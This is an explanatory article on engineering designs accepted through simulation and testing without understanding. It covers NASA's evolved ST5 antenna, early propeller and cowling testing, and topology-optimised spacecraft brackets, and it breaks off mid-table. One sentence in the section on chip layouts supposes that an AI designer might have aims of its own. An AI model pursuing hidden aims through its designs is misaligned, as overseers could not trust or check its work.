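# Engineering designs accepted on simulation and testing rather than understanding

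## What it means to accept a design without knowing why it works

An opaque design is an engineering design whose performance people can measure but whose rationale no person can state. A design's rationale is the set of reasons for its features, stated so that a person can check them. A road bridge normally has one. The depth of a beam is chosen for the load it carries, and a second engineer can redo the calculation. Some designs produced by computer programs have no such rationale. NASA has flown an antenna whose crooked shape came from a program that imitated natural selection. Manufacturers build brackets and frames by topology optimisation, in which a program calculates where in a given space the material should go. Google has made chips using a program that learned by trial and reward to place the components. People accepted all of these designs because they did well in simulation and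 in tests.

It is hard to say how much a successful test entitles engineers to believe about a design. A test shows what happened on one occasion, but anyone who accepts the design is relying on it to work on every later occasion.

### The procedure

The steps are much the same in every field, and none of them requires anyone to explain why the design has the shape it has. People write down a requirement. A design generator, which is any program that produces designs, from an evolutionary algorithm to a language model, proposes candidates. A simulator, a program that uses a model of the physics or logic, predicts how each candidate would behave. The simulator's output is used to calculate a score, which the search tries to raise or lower. The generator varies the better candidates and the cycle repeats. People then build the best design, test it, and put it into use if it meets every acceptance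 criterion, meaning every condition they stated in advance and can check by simulation, test or proof.

The Askaryan Radio Array, a particle physics experiment, uses antennas in the Antarctic ice to pick up radio waves from very energetic neutrinos striking the ice. *Using Evolutionary Algorithms to Design Antennas with Greater Sensitivity* (2021) describes an attempt to evolve a better antenna for it. The program varied a bicone, an antenna made of two cones set tip to tip, and simulation software computed how well each variant would receive from each direction. In simulation, the best variant detected down-going neutrinos better than the existing antenna. The team planned to print a prototype of it. They would put an evolved antenna in the ice for further testing if it improved on the present one by a factor of two, a threshold that concerns only performance.

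The usual argument for working this way is that experts consider too narrow a range of designs. According to *Automated Design of CubeSats and Small Spacecrafts* (2017), a team that designs a spacecraft from experience and judgement cannot systematically examine every design that would meet its goals, so it misses some it would never have thought of. This also helps to explain why such designs are hard to understand, since the team has no ready reasons for them. The other attraction is speed. In *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), Ryan McClelland of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center credits "Evolved Structures", spacecraft parts made with generative design and topology optimisation, with tenfold faster development and threefold better performance, though these are the developer's own round figures.

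People still have to think of everything the design must do. *ECLIPSE* (2026), which presents a software library for evolving scientific instruments, treats an antenna's deployability as an important constraint alongside its sensitivity. A search that scores only sensitivity may produce an antenna that no one can deploy.

### Four things that "not understood" can mean

People say of all these designs that nobody understands them, but the phrase covers at least four different situations:

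- People know the physics, but nobody can give a reason for each feature of the design.
- The design depends on a physical effect that nobody can explain.
- People can examine the design, but not the workings of the program that made it.
- Nobody has yet tried to explain the design.

Engineers seem to understand the physics of NASA's antenna without knowing the reasons for its features. Given the shape, anyone with the right software can compute how the antenna will radiate. But nobody can explain why the wire bends at one point and not a little further along, except that the whole design scored well. Optimised structures look like a milder case, because an engineer can often see roughly how the load travels through them. An evolutionary algorithm is a fairly short program that a person can read from beginning to end. Reading it does not help much, because even a complete record of which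 candidates survived would not explain the bend.

A neural network produced the chip layouts, and the numbers inside it are not reasons that a person could read and dispute. Engineers do understand the rules that govern wires and components on a chip, and they can check the finished layouts. A layout's origin matters little if these checks cover everything important, but it is a serious concern if they do not, especially when the designer is an AI system that might have aims of its own.

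None of the main cases seems to depend on an unexplained physical effect. A simulator contains only the physics its programmers put into it, so it cannot predict an effect that nobody knows about. Only a test of the built design could reveal such an effect, and only under the conditions of that test.

A design may be obscure only because nobody has tried to explain it, and this case is harder to recognize. Once an antenna works, its makers have little reason to spend months finding out why, and an outsider may take their lack of interest as proof that no explanation exists. This could partly account for the obscurity of both the antenna and the layouts.

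Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's own nature makes it impossible to know them all. By this definition, a design process that nobody has analysed is opaque, but may stop being so once someone analyses it. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity in general comes in degrees. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from people's limitations. If so, more effort or skill will not always remove it.

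### Acceptance by test before computers

This kind of opacity is much older than AI. Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people long used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose start and end they could see but whose intermediate process was invisible. Engineers developed a method for such situations, which Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, called parameter variation. They repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing the quantities that define it or the conditions in which it runs. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* traces the method back to Greek military engineers, who used it to size their catapults. In Hansen's account, the method appealed to engineers because it let them solve complex problems without completely understanding them.

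Vincenti's case study was the aircraft propeller. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926, under a $4,000 contract with the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA. They grouped the propellers into families that differed in blade twist and other features of shape, and tested them at different air and rotation speeds. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* reports the first series, which covered 48 models in a wind tunnel suited to propellers three feet across. For many years, designers used the resulting catalogue to match propellers to engines and airframes.

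Designers had a general account of how a propeller works. Corson, an engineer at NACA's Langley laboratory, points out that Rankine had a theory of propellers in 1865 and Froude another in 1878, and that the early theory agreed remarkably well with experience considering how simple its assumptions were. But designers lacked a comprehensive theory from which to calculate the best propeller for a given aeroplane, so they relied on the catalogue.

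The catalogue also had to hold for real aeroplanes. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, compared five full-sized propellers on a VE-7 aeroplane with models of the same form. Efficiency in flight was close to the model results, but thrust and absorbed power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher than the models predicted. The power figure is a little uncertain, since the engine seems to have lost about 3½ per cent of its power during the work. The models were a good guide, but full-sized tests were needed to find their modest error.

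Another NACA report, *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, later reexamined the existing measurements to look for the mechanism and offered a partial explanation. It plotted the nominal speed of the air behind the propeller against the speed of the blade tips, each as a multiple of the flight speed. Within the range of normal flight, the points fell on a straight line whose slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades.

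Medicine has accepted treatments with even less understanding of why they work, and London (2019) uses this fact to argue about medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has steadied psychiatric patients' moods for decades although researchers still cannot explain its effect. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward reliance on opaque AI, and gives both examples as the best objection to its own view. Lithium's acceptance rests on randomised trials. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, London also argues that doctors have used treatments based on causal theories that later turned out to be false, so rigorous empirical findings are more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

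This is a good argument against always demanding an explanation, but it does not apply unchanged to engineering. London's premise is that medicine is a less complete science than structural engineering. When engineers know the physics, they have less excuse for not knowing why a design works, and they also have a simulator, which medicine mostly lacks. Not all medical ethicists accept the argument even for medicine. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them when they are less accurate is a "lethal prejudice".

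### What understanding adds to a test result

It is fair to ask what anyone would gain by understanding a design that already passes its tests. Vincenti (2001) remarks in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* that the goal of science is knowledge, while that of engineering is practice. On that view, understanding is worth having only for what it allows engineers to do. Hansen's detailed history of the engine cowling shows fairly clearly what that is.

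A cowling is a metal shroud around an aircraft engine. In 1926 most engineers assumed that an air-cooled engine had to stick out into the wind, although this caused a lot of drag. Fred Weick's team at Langley tested ten arrangements, from a bare engine to a fully enclosed one, and adjusted the air inlets, exits and internal baffles until each engine ran about as cool as a bare one. The complete cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional type. It raised the top speed of a Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour. Hansen observes that the team succeeded so quickly that it did not have to understand exactly why the cowling worked.

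Because the team didn't understand why its cowling worked, it could not predict how the cowling would perform outside the tested conditions. In early 1929 Langley put cowlings on the three engines of a Fokker transport. The nose engine gave about the expected improvement, but the two wing engines gave none, although wind-tunnel results had suggested that they would benefit more. The wing engines hung slightly below the wing, and the air between the wing and the engine housing had to spread out too abruptly to follow the surfaces smoothly. Weick's team solved the problem by its usual method of testing. It tried 21 positions and found that the engine belonged in line with the wing, with its propeller well ahead. The team ran these tests only after the disappointing flight trial had shown that position mattered.

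Engineers who understand why a design works can also see how it could fail. Some manufacturers enlarged the exit openings of their engine cowlings to get more cooling air through, and in some cases lost the whole reduction in drag. Earlier tests had mostly recorded overall drag and engine temperature. Theodore Theodorsen, a physicist at Langley, later led a programme that measured air pressures inside and outside the cowling. The measurements showed that the early cowlings were "quite haphazard and often aerodynamically poor", and had cooled the engine only by forcing far too much air through. This explains why larger exits were a mistake. The original drag tests were accurate, but engineers could not tell from them which small change would spoil the result.

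Understanding why a design works also helps engineers notice when an assumption stops holding. Vincenti's example is a study of triangular wings at supersonic speed, which he directed in the late 1940s. A new theory by Allen Puckett implied that moving the thickest part of such a wing forward would reduce its drag. Vincenti's team built two wings, one with the thickest part 20 per cent of the way back and the other 50 per cent, and the first had the higher drag. Puckett had said that his calculation left out air friction, so the team immediately suspected friction. They coated the wings with a glycerin mixture that dries faster under turbulent air, and found smooth flow over about a quarter of the first wing but three quarters of the second. Moving the thickest part forward had lowered the pressure drag but made more of the flow turbulent, which raised the friction.

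In the cowling programme between 1931 and 1934, the measurements also stopped making sense, but nobody had a list of assumptions to check, and engineers in the industry began to suspect "something mysterious or unpredictable" about cowlings. The work stalled until Theodorsen took it over. Every test result depends on assumptions about the conditions under which it will remain true. A rationale records some of those assumptions, so people can monitor them while the design is in service.

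Vincenti's wings also show the risk of relying on theory alone, since Puckett's advice was wrong for real wings and it took wind tunnel tests to reveal the error. A design that is explained but untested may well be a worse choice than an opaque one that has passed many tests. If a design is opaque, it is fair to ask for other evidence that partly makes up for the lack of understanding. Tests over a wider range of conditions can partly replace prediction, deliberate attempts to break the article can expose some of the ways it fails, and instruments can monitor it in service. These substitutes all share a weakness with Weick's ten cowlings, because somebody must first think of the condition to vary or the quantity to measure.

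## Turning a requirement into a score: NASA's evolved antenna

The makers of NASA's evolved antenna published the requirement it had to meet and the formulas they used to turn that requirement into a score. The antenna flew in 2006 on Space Technology 5 (ST5), a mission of three 25-kilogram satellites that tested new components while measuring the Earth's magnetic field.

### The requirement

NASA hired a contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, to design the antennas in the usual way. A group centred on NASA's Ames Research Center worked independently on the same problem with an evolutionary algorithm. Linden, Hornby and colleagues list what the antenna had to do:

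| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain | At least 0 dBic between 40° and 80° from the zenith, all the way round |
| Standing-wave ratio when transmitting (8470 MHz) | Under 1.2 |
| Standing-wave ratio when receiving (7209.125 MHz) | Under 1.5 |
| Input impedance | 50 ohms |
| Mass | Under 165 g |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a particular direction. The unit dBic compares it, in decibels, with an imaginary antenna that sends circularly polarised waves equally in all directions. An antenna with a gain of 0 dBic in some direction radiates as strongly that way as the imaginary one, while one with 3 dBic radiates about twice as strongly and one with −5 dBic about a third as strongly. The zenith is the direction straight out from the satellite's deck.

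The standing-wave ratio measures how much of the signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. A ratio of 1 means that nothing bounces back. At 1.2 the antenna reflects just under 1 per cent of the power, and at 1.5 it reflects 4 per cent.

NASA also issued a "desired" specification, which favoured higher gain near the level of the deck: 2 dBic at 80° and 4 dBic at 90°. The contractor's antenna, a quadrifilar helix made of four spiralling wires, came closer to these values but did not strictly meet the requirements. Lohn, Linden and colleagues report in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2003) that the mission managers accepted it anyway. Lohn, Hornby and Linden later cited the same shortfall in an award entry as evidence that their evolved antenna had beaten the human designers. Both accounts are accurate, but the managers evidently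 did not treat the written requirement as a definitive statement of what they needed.

### How the program built antennas

An evolutionary algorithm applies the usual cycle of simulation, scoring and variation to a population of candidate designs. It drops the worse ones and makes new ones by randomly changing or combining the better ones, without a reason for any particular change.

To use such an algorithm, people first need a way to write designs that a program can vary. The Ames group invented a small language for building antennas out of wire. The instruction `forward(length, radius)` adds a straight piece of wire and moves to its end, while `rotate-x`, `rotate-y` and `rotate-z` turn the direction of the next piece. For example, a 30° turn followed by `forward(1.0, 0.032)` adds a wire 1 centimetre long and 0.032 centimetres in radius in the new direction. Each candidate was a tree of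 these instructions, starting from a short vertical feed wire. The wire could branch wherever the tree did.

The program built only one arm of the antenna in this way. The group had decided from experience that the antenna should have four identical arms, so the program copied the arm three times, rotating each copy a further 90°. People had therefore settled much of the design before the search began.

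A simulator called NEC4 then calculated how each candidate would radiate. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made simulating all of it too slow, so the group treated the deck as an infinite sheet of metal during the search. Afterwards, they reanalysed the designs on a finite sheet with the real deck's shape and size.

The group also allowed for imprecise manufacture. It evaluated each candidate several times, with small random changes to the angles of the joints and the thickness of the wire, and kept only the worst score. A shape that worked only when perfectly made would score badly. Lohn and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, though this was not a requirement.

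The tree-building algorithm worked with 200 candidates at a time. SpaceNews reported that the initial design took about ten hours on 80 personal computers. Project leader Jason Lohn said the software examined millions of designs in that time.

### The first score

The program had to reduce everything it knew about a candidate to one number, F, which it tried to make as small as possible:

F = vswr × gain_error × gain_outlier

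The first factor, *vswr*, multiplies the standing-wave ratios at the two frequencies after adjusting each one. At the transmit frequency, a ratio above 1.15 incurs a penalty of twice the excess, so a ratio of 1.3 counts as 1.3 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.6. At the receive frequency, the penalty begins at 1.25. Any ratio below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so lowering it further doesn't improve the score. Both penalties start below the limit in the specification, which pushes the search towards designs with some margin.

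The second factor, *gain_error*, measures how far the gain falls below 0.5 dBic. The program checked the gain in roughly 800 directions, spaced every five degrees between 40° and 90° from the zenith and all the way round. The factor starts at 1 and increases by a tenth of the shortfall in each direction. The specification required only 0 dBic, but Lohn and colleagues added half a decibel to allow for errors in the simulation.

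The third factor, *gain_outlier*, counts the directions in which the antenna practically fails the requirement. It also starts at 1 and increases by 0.1 for each direction with a gain below 0.01 dBic, no matter how far below.

An antenna with no faults scores 1.1 × 1.1 × 1 × 1 = 1.21. If the gain in a single direction drops to 0.4 dBic, which still meets the specification, the score rises only to about 1.22. If it drops to −0.5 dBic, both gain factors rise from 1 to 1.1 and the score rises to about 1.46. The formula thus penalizes a small failure much more than a small loss of margin.

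Even so, a low score did not guarantee that an antenna met the specification. An antenna with a standing-wave ratio slightly over the limit could score better than one that met every limit but had less gain to spare. The formula also had no term for mass or size, though these hardly mattered for a few bent wires. The engineers still had to check the winning antenna against each requirement separately.

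### A change of orbit

The satellites were supposed to share another mission's rocket into a very high orbit, about 35,000 kilometres up. According to *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004), no suitable ride became available. In early 2004 NASA planned a launch on a small Pegasus rocket instead, into a polar orbit between 300 and 4,500 kilometres high. The first evolved antenna was already in flight-qualification tests.

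Because of the lower orbit, the antenna also had to work overhead, so NASA added a requirement for a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° from the zenith. The requirement was modest, but the engineers understood why no antenna with four identical arms could meet it.

A radio wave travelling straight up has a horizontal electric field. A quarter turn leaves the four-arm antenna unchanged, so it must also leave the field directly above the antenna unchanged. But a quarter turn changes the direction of any horizontal field, so the field there must be zero. The antenna therefore sends nothing straight up, whatever the shape of its arms. Engineers call such a gap a null.

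Without this understanding, the group could have let the program try four-arm shapes indefinitely and never met the new requirement. The first antenna's measured gain fell steeply near the zenith, but that measurement alone could not show whether another four-arm shape would do better. The group switched to a single arm, and also ruled out forks in the wire because it had found forked antennas hard to make precisely enough.

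It then rewrote the gain part of the score. Each angle now had a target, a lower "outlier" limit and a weight. A gain at or above the target had no penalty. Between the target and the limit, the penalty was the shortfall from the target. Below the limit, every further decibel counted three times.

For example, at 50° from the zenith the target was 2.0 dBic and the outlier limit was 0.0 dBic. An antenna with a gain of −1 dBic was 3 decibels short of the target. The 2 decibels above the limit counted once and the 1 below it counted three times, so the penalty was 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The weight for that angle at the transmitting frequency was 3.0, so the weighted penalty was 15. With a gain of +1 dBic, it would have been 3.

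At 20° from the zenith, the same gain of −1 dBic would have added a penalty of only 5 × 0.4 = 2, because the mission needed less gain there. The specification allowed −5 dBic at that angle, so the score still rewarded improvements that NASA did not require, though only weakly. The largest weight, 4.0, applied at 70°. People chose these weights to steer the search rather than deriving them from the specification or from physics, and different weights might well have produced a different antenna.

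The group also replaced *gain_outlier* with a measure of smoothness, based on how much the gain varied around the antenna at each angle from the zenith. The satellites spin, so uneven gain would make the signal rise and fall with every turn.

*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that the group designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month of the change. NASA approved one of them, ST5-33-142-7, for flight.

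The new orbit also made the evolved antenna more important to the mission. Carlisle and colleagues had planned to carry it on only one or two satellites, as a backup and a demonstration. But the helix had a sharp dip in gain at the zenith and would not have performed acceptably with the 10-metre dish at McMurdo in Antarctica, the station with the best view of the satellites. Nobody had yet built the evolved antennas for flight, and the group could redesign them quickly. The mission team decided to put one on every satellite and give it an equal share of the signal.

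### Tests on the ground

The first evolved antenna, ST5-3-10, was tested in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio echoes, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Lohn and colleagues reported that it met all the performance requirements, but its measured standing-wave ratios were slightly above the limits. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the ratios would be acceptable once the mismatch was corrected. They were probably right, but their claim that the antenna met all the requirements rested partly on this prediction rather than on measurement.

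ST5-3-10 never flew. A separate chamber test at Goddard confirmed that its successor met the revised requirements. Carlisle and Webb, in *Space Technology 5*, describe a full qualification programme for all the mission's components, followed by tests of the complete satellites for vibration, shock, extreme temperatures in a vacuum, and electrical and magnetic interference.

In 2003, the group estimated that its first antenna took three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's helix. The estimate seems to leave out most of the software development, since SpaceNews reports that four computer scientists spent two years on the evolutionary program. The redesign is better evidence of the method's speed, because the program already existed and the engineers mostly had to change the score.

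The group's papers differ on whether its first antennas outperformed the contractor's. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) calls them comparable in performance. The abstract of *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) says that both outperformed it. The answer may depend on whether one judges by the required gain or by the desired gain at low angles, where the contractor's helix was strong.

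Linden and colleagues also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, since each satellite carries one antenna on its top deck and one on its bottom deck:

| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two helices | 38% |
| One helix and one evolved antenna | 80% |
| Two evolved antennas | 93% |

Each satellite flew with one evolved antenna and one helix, so 80 per cent is the figure closest to the flight arrangement. But it may not describe the evolved antenna that flew. The antenna paired with the helix is labelled ST5-104.33 in the caption to the measured patterns, and was probably the other one that the group built after the orbit changed. The measurements are good evidence that evolved antennas of this kind were efficient, but weaker evidence of the flight design's exact efficiency.

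### In orbit

The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and operated until 30 June. Their evolved antennas were the first hardware in space that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. Carlisle and Webb report that the mission used them extensively and that they "performed very well". NASA's *Enabling Technologies* gives their result as "Operated well within specification."

These general verdicts do not include a measured gain. The detailed validation report is export-controlled and available only to US persons who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The public record therefore shows that the antennas worked for about three months, but the evidence that they radiated in the predicted pattern comes from chamber tests.

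In *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space*, a company announcement carried by Microwave Journal, Victor Sank, the mission's communications lead, said that he would have specified evolved antennas in all six positions if he had known about them in time. Derek Linden, one of the designers, said in the same announcement that evolved antennas had "nearly always worked as predicted by simulation" when first built. Linden's firm had helped design the antenna and was promoting it, and "nearly always" implies exceptions that the announcement does not describe.

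The group then evolved an antenna element for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite. It ran about 150 separate searches and refined the 23 best results, of which only one exceeded the specification. The group checked that design with a more accurate simulator, adjusted it slightly and built it. Laboratory measurements largely agreed with the simulation, but the mission's managers would decide whether to fly it.

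An automated search also produced the antennas for LADEE, a NASA lunar orbiter whose mission ended in April 2014. They worked better than expected for eight months. LADEE carried no other antennas, so it depended on the search's results more than ST5 had.

### Can anyone explain the shape?

NASA's *Evolved Antenna* says that most human designers would never think of a shape like the ST5 antenna's. The antenna's makers did not claim that it was inexplicable. Many clever inventions are hard to think of but easy to explain afterwards.

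People can explain several of the antenna's features. It has one arm because four identical arms would leave a null overhead. Its wire has no forks because forks were hard to make accurately. Webb, Carlisle and Slavin, in *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission*, attribute the antenna's efficiency of over 90 per cent to the lack of a matching network, the extra circuit that the helix needed between its wires and its cable.

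Field theory also explains how the antenna produces its pattern. Current flows along the wire, and every short piece of wire sends out waves. In some directions the waves from different pieces arrive in step and reinforce each other, and in others they partly cancel. The simulator adds up these waves, and an engineer can check the sum.

Field theory does not explain why each bend is exactly where it is, because every piece of the wire affects both the standing-wave ratio and the gain in many directions. A bend therefore doesn't have its own function the way a beam in a bridge does. The instructions that generated the antenna don't explain the positions either. In the program for ST5-3-10, Lohn and colleagues found sequences of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough.

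An engineer could learn more by moving each bend in the simulator and recording what changed. This would show which bends matter most and how far each could move before the antenna failed, but not why the wire has this arrangement rather than a completely different one. For the original orbit, the group ran a second algorithm, which described each arm by the coordinates of its points and did not allow forks. It produced a different antenna, yet Lohn, Hornby and Linden found that the two performed very similarly. Many shapes could probably have met the requirement, and the program delivered whichever good one it happened to reach. The antenna's details are therefore hard to explain, but there may be no reason for some of them.

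This did little harm because an antenna is a simple part that can be tested thoroughly. A bent wire has no software, memory or moving parts, so it responds to the same signal in the same way each time unless something damages it. The antenna had to work at two frequencies and over a known range of directions, and engineers could measure its performance across all of these in a chamber. They could also use a mock-up to measure how the satellite's body affected the antenna, and test separately whether it would survive launch and the temperatures of space. The cowlings on the Fokker transport had failed in a position that nobody had tested, but the ST5 tests covered most of what the antenna would meet in service. The engineers therefore had little need to predict its behaviour beyond the tests, which is where a rationale would have been most useful.

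A failure would also have been tolerable, because each satellite had a conventional antenna on its other deck and the mission was meant to try out new technology. The project's main difficulty came from a change in the requirement, and the engineers dealt with it through reasoning they could explain.

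## Choosing loads and limits: topology-optimised structures

Engineers who use topology optimisation usually take a standard score, unlike those who evolved the ST5 antenna, who had to devise their own. Most programs look for the stiffest structure that a given amount of material allows. The engineers' main decisions are which loads and limits to enter. If they leave out a load that the part will meet in service, the program may remove the material that would have carried it.

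### How the method works

An engineer first marks out the space that the part may fill, the surfaces where it joins other parts, and any regions that must stay empty, such as the path of a light beam. The program then runs a loop:

1. It divides the space into small elements, often cubes, and gives each one a density x between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid).
2. It calculates how far each point of the structure moves under the loads.
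3. It works out how much the stiffness of the whole structure would change if each element had slightly more or less material.
4. It moves material from elements where it does little to elements where it does more, and returns to step 2. The loop ends when the layout hardly changes.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for the densities that minimise

c = FᵀU, subject to K(x)U = F and Σ vₑxₑ ≤ V.

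F lists the forces and U the movements they cause. K is the stiffness matrix of the whole structure, and it depends on the densities. Element e has volume vₑ and density xₑ, and V is the total amount of material the engineer allows. The score c is the compliance, which is the sum of each force multiplied by the distance its point of contact moves. A force of 100 newtons that pushes its point down by 2 millimetres contributes 0.2 joules, the work it would do if it acted at full strength throughout the movement. A stiff structure has a low compliance.

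Left like this, the program would fill much of the space with half-dense material, which nobody can mill from a block of aluminium. The usual remedy is called SIMP, for "solid isotropic material with penalisation". It makes intermediate densities a bad bargain by setting the stiffness of each element to

Eₑ = xₑᵖE₀,

where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and p is usually 3. An element of density 0.5 then uses half the material but has only 0.5³ = 1/8 of the stiffness. Most elements therefore end up close to 0 or 1.

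Step 3 also has a simple formula:

∂c/∂xₑ = −p xₑᵖ⁻¹E₀ uₑᵀk₀uₑ

The last part, uₑᵀk₀uₑ, measures how much the loads deform the element. The more they deform it, the more the structure gains from extra material there. McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, describes the effect as eliminating the elements with low stress. He prefers a newer technique, the level-set method, which moves the surface of the part instead of changing densities, and says it generally gives parts that perform better and are easier to make.

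When there are several load cases (sets of forces and supports), the program has to find one layout that works for all of them. It has no information about any other load.

### A support designed for one load

Suppose a support must hold up a vertical load P at height h, and its material can safely take a stress of σ. A single vertical bar with a hinge at each end needs a cross-section of P/σ, so its volume is Ph/σ. No lighter support would be strong enough. For a single load, the lightest frame that is strong enough has the same layout as the stiffest frame of a given weight, so a topology optimiser would choose this bar too, even though the slightest sideways push would make the bar fall over.

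Now replace it with two bars that meet at the load and lean away from the vertical by an angle θ, one to each side. Each bar carries a force of P/(2 cos θ) and is h/cos θ long, so the total volume is

2 × P/(2σ cos θ) × h/cos θ = Ph/(σ cos²θ).

At θ = 15°, the two bars need 1/cos²15° = 1.07 times the material of the single bar. A sideways load H in the plane of the bars stretches one and squeezes the other, each with a force of H/(2 sin θ). Each bar can take P/(2 cos θ), so the largest sideways load they can carry without the vertical load is P tan 15° = 0.27P. A program given only the vertical load will still choose the single bar, because it uses less material.

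These figures assume hinged ends, equal strength in tension and compression, no buckling, and a sideways load that acts alone. Under the full vertical load, the leaning bars are already at their limit. To carry a sideways load of 0.1P at the same time, they need another 0.1/(sin 15° cos 15°) = 0.40 units of material, which brings the total to 1.47 times that of the single bar. The engineer therefore has to decide which loads can occur and which of them can occur together.

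### What the engineer has to specify

McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* gives working rules for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. For a preliminary design, the engineers estimate the launch load from the mass the part must hold. If the part supports components of 5 and 10 kilograms, they add 20 per cent for the part itself, for a total of 18 kilograms, and look up the matching acceleration, about 32 times gravity. They apply this acceleration along each of three axes as a separate load case. A kick from an astronaut is another load case, since it won't happen during launch.

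Separate load cases for each axis are less risky than the two-bar example might suggest. In a linear calculation, the combined stress from three loads can't exceed the sum of their separate stresses, so a safety factor of 3 covers any combination of them. McClelland suggests starting with a factor of 2 to 3. But no such factor covers a load applied at a different place on the part. One of his designs had four separate bolt pads and was stiffer for its weight than a version with the pads joined. The pads bent during machining, presumably because nobody had included the cutter's force as a load.

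Programs can also fail to support a load that engineers did enter. If a part holds one component of 10 kilograms and another of half a kilogram, the software sometimes leaves the lighter one's mount disconnected from the rest of the part. This mistake is easy to see, and one of McClelland's remedies is to enter a larger load than the real one. He also advises engineers to add a few spare threaded holes, because they often find they need somewhere to fasten a cable or a thermal blanket.

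A structure can buckle at a load far below the one a strength calculation allows. An aluminium rod one metre long that must carry 10,000 newtons at a stress of 100 megapascals needs a cross-section of 100 square millimetres, which makes it about 11 millimetres thick. A hinged bar bows sideways at a load of π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, L the length of the bar and I a measure of how well its cross-section resists bending. This rod would buckle at about 540 newtons, roughly a twentieth of the intended load. The failure is sudden, and the ordinary stress calculation does not predict it. McClelland writes that engineers at Goddard have not yet explored buckling limits well in the optimisation itself, though their designs generally pass a buckling check afterwards.

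Compliance also does not depend on how often a load is repeated. A part may survive a load once and crack after a hundred thousand repetitions, so an engineer who overlooks fatigue may find out only when parts crack in service. If fatigue life falls with the fifth power of stress, a plausible figure for metals, then 20 per cent more stress shortens it by about 60 per cent. The optimiser's coarse model misses local peaks of stress near the bolts, so Goddard's engineers analyse the finished shape again in finer detail. They must still decide which peaks are real. In one of McClelland's examples, the calculated stress is 232.5 megapascals at a bolted joint but 83 one element away. He generally allows engineers to use the lower figure, since the model unrealistically treats the joint as perfectly rigid. This seems reasonable for a single load, but it leaves some doubt about the stress where a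 crack might start.

A missing minimum thickness usually shows up much sooner, when a machinist can't make the part or someone bends it while handling it. In NASA (2023), McClelland warns that the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin, so a person needs to check its results. Thin members are also hard to simulate, and he asks for at least two or three mesh elements through their thickness.

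Engineers rarely know the loads exactly, so robust optimisation replaces each fixed load with a range. *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads* (Kočvara, 2013) distinguishes two ways to do this. In the stochastic approach, the load is random, and the program typically minimises the average compliance plus some multiple of its spread. In the worst-case approach, the engineer states a set of possible loads, and the program minimises the highest compliance that any of them produces. If that set includes even a tiny sideways load, the program will reject the single bar, because the bar has no stiffness in that direction.

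*Finite Strain Robust Topology Optimization Considering Multiple Uncertainties* (2025) compares an ordinary design with three that allow for random variation in the load, with standard deviations of 6, 8 and 10 newtons. As the load varied, compliance changed most in the ordinary design and least in the 10-newton design. A part without this robustness may perform well on a test rig that applies the load squarely, but flex too much in service when the load comes at a slight angle. Even with robust optimisation, someone has to choose how much variation the design should allow for.

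3D-printed parts need further checks. The optimiser assumes uniform material, but printed metal can contain internal flaws, and its strength can depend on the machine and software used to make it. If one member of a slender structure is flawed, the load may have no other path. NASA's standard for printed parts, NASA-STD-6030, requires extra testing and inspection before flight. McClelland's guide recommends basing the strength of flight parts on tests rather than on the vendor's figures, and mentions X-ray tomography as a way to find hidden flaws. It also recommends milling unless the shape or material calls for printing, because a milled part in a familiar alloy is the cheapest to qualify. Without these checks, a printed part may fail even though others of the same design have passed.

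### NASA's evolved structures

McClelland's best-documented example is a bracket for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope that studies planets around other stars. The bracket had to hold a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly without blocking the light. It also had to withstand accelerations of 10 times gravity vertically and 3 times gravity sideways, mainly because of the jolt when the parachute opens. Its lowest natural frequency had to be above 100 hertz so that the instrument's refrigerator would not set it vibrating. Its target mass was 0.2 kilograms.

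Two engineers worked on the problem for two days and produced four versions. The software took about an hour, after half an hour of preparation by one engineer. McClelland (2023), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, gives these calculated results:

| Design | Mass (kg) | Lowest natural frequency (Hz) | Highest stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, version 1 | 0.59 | 137 | 26.3 |
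| Engineers, version 2 | 0.18 | 37 | 189 |
| Engineers, version 3 | 0.27 | 65 | 103 |
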